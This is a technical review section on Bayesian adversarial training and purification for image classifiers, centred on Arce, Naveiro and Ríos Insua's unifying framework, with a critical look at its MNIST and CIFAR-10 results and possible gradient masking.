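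None of the studies described here reports all four of clean accuracy, robust accuracy, ECE and OOD AUROC for the same adversarially trained Bayesian networks. None tests OOD detection on adversarially perturbed OOD images either.

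## A 2025 comparison of Bayesian adversarial training and purification

The purification studies described earlier used ordinary classifiers, and the adversarially trained Bayesian networks classified images without purifying them first. In *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) derived adversarial training and purification from a single model of the attacker and tested both on the same Bayesian network.

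### The attacker as a probability distribution

Ordinary adversarial training assumes an attacker who always finds the most damaging permitted change. A real defender does not know which attack to expect, or whether an image has been attacked at all. Arce and colleagues therefore describe the attacker by a probability distribution, the adversarial channel:

$$p(x' \mid x, \theta)$$

The channel gives the probability that a clean image $x$ reaches the classifier as $x'$. It depends on the weights $\theta$ because an attacker may know the network and tailor the change to it. A simple channel might leave the image unchanged 40% of the time and otherwise take one gradient step and add random noise. The channel could also be a second neural network that learns to generate harmful changes.

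### Training against the channel

The training-time defence treats the attacked version $x'_i$ of each training image as an unknown quantity and assumes that the label depends on $x'_i$. Averaging over everything the attacker might have done gives a new likelihood for each label:

$$r_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \sim p(x' \mid x_i, \theta)}\left[p(y_i \mid x'_i, \theta)\right]$$

The robust posterior follows from Bayes' rule:

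$$p_R(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_i r_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

At test time the network averages its predictions over this posterior in the usual way, so the defence adds no work after training.

In practice, Arce and colleagues fit the posterior by variational inference and average the logarithm of the probability instead of taking the logarithm of the average. Suppose the channel attacks half the time, and the network assigns the correct label a probability of 90% on the clean image and 20% on the attacked one. The exact loss is $-\log 0.55 = 0.60$, while the substitute is the average of 0.11 and 1.61, or 0.86. The substitute is never smaller than the exact loss and penalises failures under attack more heavily. It also changes the best solution to a Gibbs posterior, the generalised kind that Sabanayagam and colleagues used for regression.

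This matters for the claim that the framework is fully Bayesian. If the channel ignores the true label, the likelihoods $r_\theta$ sum to one over the labels, as they should. But the usual training attack and the learned attacker in these experiments both use the label, so the likelihoods sum to less than one. The robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues has the same fault. It is a special case of $r_\theta$ in which the channel leaves the image unchanged a quarter of the time and otherwise makes the worst permitted change. The Gibbs posterior remains valid, but its uncertainty is not guaranteed to be well calibrated.

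### Inferring the clean image

The test-time defence starts from a network trained on clean images. It assumes that the label depends on the original image, which the classifier never sees, and reasons backwards from what it receives:

$$p(x \mid x', \theta) \propto p(x' \mid x, \theta)\, p(x)$$

A clean image $x$ is a likely origin of $x'$ if it is plausible in itself and the attacker could easily have turned it into $x'$. The defence averages the network's predictions over all possible origins. Diffusion purification instead passes a single restored image to the classifier in each run.

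The formula needs a probability for every possible clean image. Arce and colleagues avoid this by using the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as the only candidates. For one sampled set of weights $\theta_s$, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{p}_s(y \mid x') = \sum_i w_{si}\, p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s), \qquad w_{si} = \frac{p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)}{\sum_k p(x' \mid x_k, \theta_s)}$$

Suppose there are two candidate training images, a three and an eight, and the attacker is four times as likely to have produced $x'$ from the three. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, so if the network classifies both images correctly with full confidence, the answer is "three" with a probability of 80%. The network classifies only the training images, and $x'$ affects only how much each prediction counts.

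The method has two versions, which combine the sampled networks differently. The offline version weights them equally, while the online version weights each network by the denominator above, which measures how likely $x'$ is to arrive given that network. The online version is closer to the exact Bayesian answer, because an attacked image is also evidence about which weights the attacker was exploiting.

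### Older defences as limiting cases

Ordinary adversarial training results when the channel always makes the most damaging change, the prior is flat, and the engineer keeps only the most probable set of weights. Maximising the robust posterior is then the same as minimising the worst-case loss. Keeping the whole posterior instead gives the robust Gibbs posterior of Sabanayagam and colleagues. TRADES needs an extra penalty for differences between clean and attacked predictions. This penalty depends on the training data, so it cannot be part of an ordinary prior, and Arce and colleagues again have to rely on generalised Bayesian inference.

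Randomised smoothing is the limiting case of the test-time defence in which the weights are fixed, the attacker adds Gaussian noise, and every clean image is equally plausible. The probability of the noise depends only on the distance between the clean and received images, so the possible clean images follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the received one. Averaging predictions over this distribution is the same as averaging over noisy copies of the received image, as smoothing does. The purifiers in these experiments do not gain a certified radius from this connection, because they replace the Gaussian distribution with a set of training images.

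### The flaw in Bayesian Adversarial Learning

An earlier method also put a probability distribution on the attacker. In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, Ye and Zhu (2018) set up a game between a learner and a data generator that produces harmful training data. They used Gibbs sampling, which draws each of the two unknowns in turn from its distribution given the current value of the other. This is a standard way to sample from a joint distribution, provided that the conditional distributions are consistent with a single joint distribution.

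Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution over the data and the weights has both of Ye and Zhu's conditional distributions. A small example with two networks shows why. Suppose data set A fools network 1 and data set B fools network 2. The generator favours data that cause errors, so it picks A 90% of the time given network 1 and B 90% of the time given network 2. The learner favours networks that avoid errors, so it picks network 2 90% of the time given A and network 1 90% of the time given B. The generator's rule requires A and network 1 to occur together more often than chance, but the learner's rule requires them to occur together less often, so no joint distribution can satisfy both.

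The sampler still runs, but its output depends on whether the generator or the learner took the last turn. Network 1 is paired with A 90% of the time just after the generator's turn, but only 10% of the time just after the learner's. The sampled weights are therefore not draws from any posterior that the two rules define, and their spread is not clearly a measure of uncertainty.

The proof does not show that the method fails as a defence. A conference reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* wrote that the method did slightly better than other adversarial training methods on clothing images and traffic signs.

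### Results on MNIST

The main experiment used a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with an independent Gaussian distribution for each weight. Attacks could change an image by at most 2 in l2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to change each of the 784 pixels by about 0.07.

Arce and colleagues compared these defences, among others:

- Standard adversarial training, with half of each batch clean and half attacked by a single gradient step.
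- Noisy one-step training, which is the same except that it adds Gaussian noise to the attacked images.
- Mixed attacks, with 40% noisy clean images and 60% one-step attacks, divided equally among three loss functions.
- A learned attacker, with half of each batch clean and half altered by a second network that trains alongside the classifier.
- Online and offline purification.

PGD took 50 steps. Accuracies are in per cent, and lower NLL is better:

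| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Clean NLL | NLL under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87 | 14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Noisy one-step training | 96 | 67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixed attacks | 97 | 70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attacker | 96 | 60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Online purification | 89 | 81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Offline purification | 87 | 77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |

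Purification had the highest accuracy under PGD but lost seven to nine points on clean digits. Training on mixed attacks lost no clean accuracy and had the best NLL of any defence, with or without an attack. This required clean images in the training mixture. Without them, clean accuracy was 84% for noisy one-step training and 59% for training against the learned attacker. Including clean images also raised accuracy under PGD, from 58% to 67% and from 47% to 60% respectively.

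The order of the best defences is less certain than the table suggests. Arce and colleagues report standard deviations across three test sets, and the figure for mixed-attack training under PGD was 2 points. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of attacked versions of each image used in mixed-attack training. With one version, accuracy under PGD averaged 67% with a standard deviation of 27 points, which probably reflects differences between training runs. With 50 versions, accuracy averaged 99% on clean digits, ten points above online purification, and 83% under PGD, slightly above online purification.

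### Why the purifiers' confidence is so poor

A classifier that gave every digit a probability of 10% would have an NLL of 2.30. Both purifiers have a worse (higher) NLL than this on clean digits, although they classify almost nine in ten correctly. Arce and colleagues attribute the purifiers' loss of clean accuracy to oversmoothing, which makes the predicted probabilities more uniform. But more uniform probabilities would bring NLL towards 2.30 and could not raise it to 10.18.

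The purifiers must instead be extremely confident when they are wrong. A correct prediction adds at most 2.30 to the total, because the most likely of the ten labels always has a probability of at least 10%. For the average to reach 10.18, the 13% of digits that offline purification gets wrong must add more than 60 each on average, which corresponds to a probability below $10^{-26}$ for the true label.

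The formula for the weights probably explains this. With Gaussian noise of 0.5 per pixel, a training image at an l2 distance of 5 from the received image gets about 3.6 billion times the weight of one at a distance of 6. Nearly all the weight then goes to one training image, and the purifier copies the network's confident answer for it, even if it shows a different digit from the received image.

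Temperature scaling would reduce the NLL to 2.30 or lower, because a very high temperature gives every label the same probability. Arce and colleagues do not report scaled results or ECE. NLL also depends on accuracy, so their table does not show how much of the problem a single temperature could fix.

### Rejecting the more uncertain half

Arce and colleagues also tested whether predictive entropy could filter out unfamiliar images under attack. They mixed equal numbers of MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing images. They attacked the digits with PGD+, the two-stage attack on label and entropy, to cause wrong labels and raise entropy, and attacked the clothing images to lower entropy. They then discarded the half of the images with the highest entropy and measured accuracy on the rest.

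Training with mixed attacks or the learned attacker did better than both purifiers at every attack strength, including those where purification had been more accurate on digits alone. The purifiers also did worse without an attack, though the online version did slightly better than the offline one. The other results were largely similar to those of the classification tests.

Arce and colleagues blame the simplifications in their purifiers. Using training images as the only candidates seems particularly harmful, because a picture of a shoe then gets a weighted average of predictions for digits. If one digit receives nearly all the weight, that average has almost no entropy and the shoe passes the filter. Mirzaei and Mathis had warned that purification could make unfamiliar inputs look familiar, and this version does so by design. The discarded denominator of the weights could help, because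 it should be very small for an image that no digit is likely to have produced. However, the test used only entropy.

The score combines detection with classification. If 80% of the remaining images are digits and the network labels 90% of those correctly, the score is 72%. A perfect filter followed by a classifier with 72% accuracy would get the same score, so the ranking reflects the whole system rather than OOD detection alone.

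### Did the attacks take purification into account?

Arce and colleagues call their attacks white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model completely. They do not say, in the main text or the supplement, whether the attacker differentiated through the purification or attacked the underlying network alone. This matters because earlier purifiers lost much of their apparent robustness once attackers computed gradients through the whole pipeline.

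The results give some reason to doubt that the attacks properly tested online purification. Going from one attack step to 50 lowered the undefended network's accuracy from 32% to 6%, but accuracy with online purification fell only from 83% to 81%. In a regression test on wine quality, the one-step attack reduced the online purifier's average error from 1.11 to 1.07. The difference is small, but an attack aimed at the purified prediction should not reduce its error.

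Attacking through the purifier might also be difficult because the weights jump from one training image to another, which would be a form of gradient masking. The attack would also be slow. One online prediction took 2.47 seconds on MNIST, about 1,500 times as long as an ordinary Bayesian prediction, even with only five sampled networks and 100 training images, so 50 attack steps would take about two minutes per digit.

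Some of the robustness may be real. To change the predicted class, an attacker has to make a digit look more like the attacked version of a training image from another class, which may require a larger change than fooling a network directly. An attack that targets the weights $w_{si}$ would show how large a change is needed.

### A weak baseline and puzzling CIFAR-10 results

The comparison with standard adversarial training is also doubtful. The baseline's clean accuracy of 87% is unusually low for MNIST, where Tsipras and colleagues reported 97.4% after adversarial training. The baseline's clean NLL is worse than that of a uniform guess, so the model is extremely confident in its mistakes, whereas the robust CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench are mostly underconfident.

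Arce and colleagues trained the baseline on one-step attacks because their own defences also used them. In the supplement, they repeat the test with a baseline trained on multi-step PGD and conclude that nothing important changes. That is true of accuracy under PGD at a limit of 2, which was 15%. But clean accuracy rose to 95%, and NLL on almost unaltered digits was between 0.3 and 0.4, so mixed attacks lost most of their advantage on clean digits. The new baseline also kept 77% accuracy at a limit of about 1 and 41% at 1.5.

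Noisy one-step training beat the standard baseline by 53 points under PGD, which Arce and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the channel. But the two methods may also differ in whether they use Bayesian averaging. Arce and colleagues describe all their models as Bayesian, yet in the CIFAR-10 experiments they call standard adversarial training a point-estimate method, meaning it learns a single set of weights. If this also holds for MNIST, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of Bayesian averaging.

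On CIFAR-10, a shallow network trained on mixed attacks had 91% accuracy on clean images and 79% under PGD, compared with 92% and 73% for standard adversarial training. Its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was worse on clean images, at 0.35 against 0.30, but better under PGD, at 0.62 against 0.73.

These figures should be read with caution because the undefended network kept 44% accuracy at an l2 limit of 2. In Augustin and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell to 0% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. Either the pixel scales differ or the attack was weak. PGD was also barely stronger than a single-step attack, which reduced accuracy to 45% for the undefended network and 80% for the one trained on mixed attacks.

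A test with an 18-layer network adds little evidence, because standard adversarial training reached only about 40% clean accuracy. Training with mixed attacks reached 79% accuracy on clean images, 52% under a one-step attack and 53% under PGD. The reported attacks all rely on gradients and do not include AutoAttack, so gradient masking could explain the accuracies under attack on both datasets.
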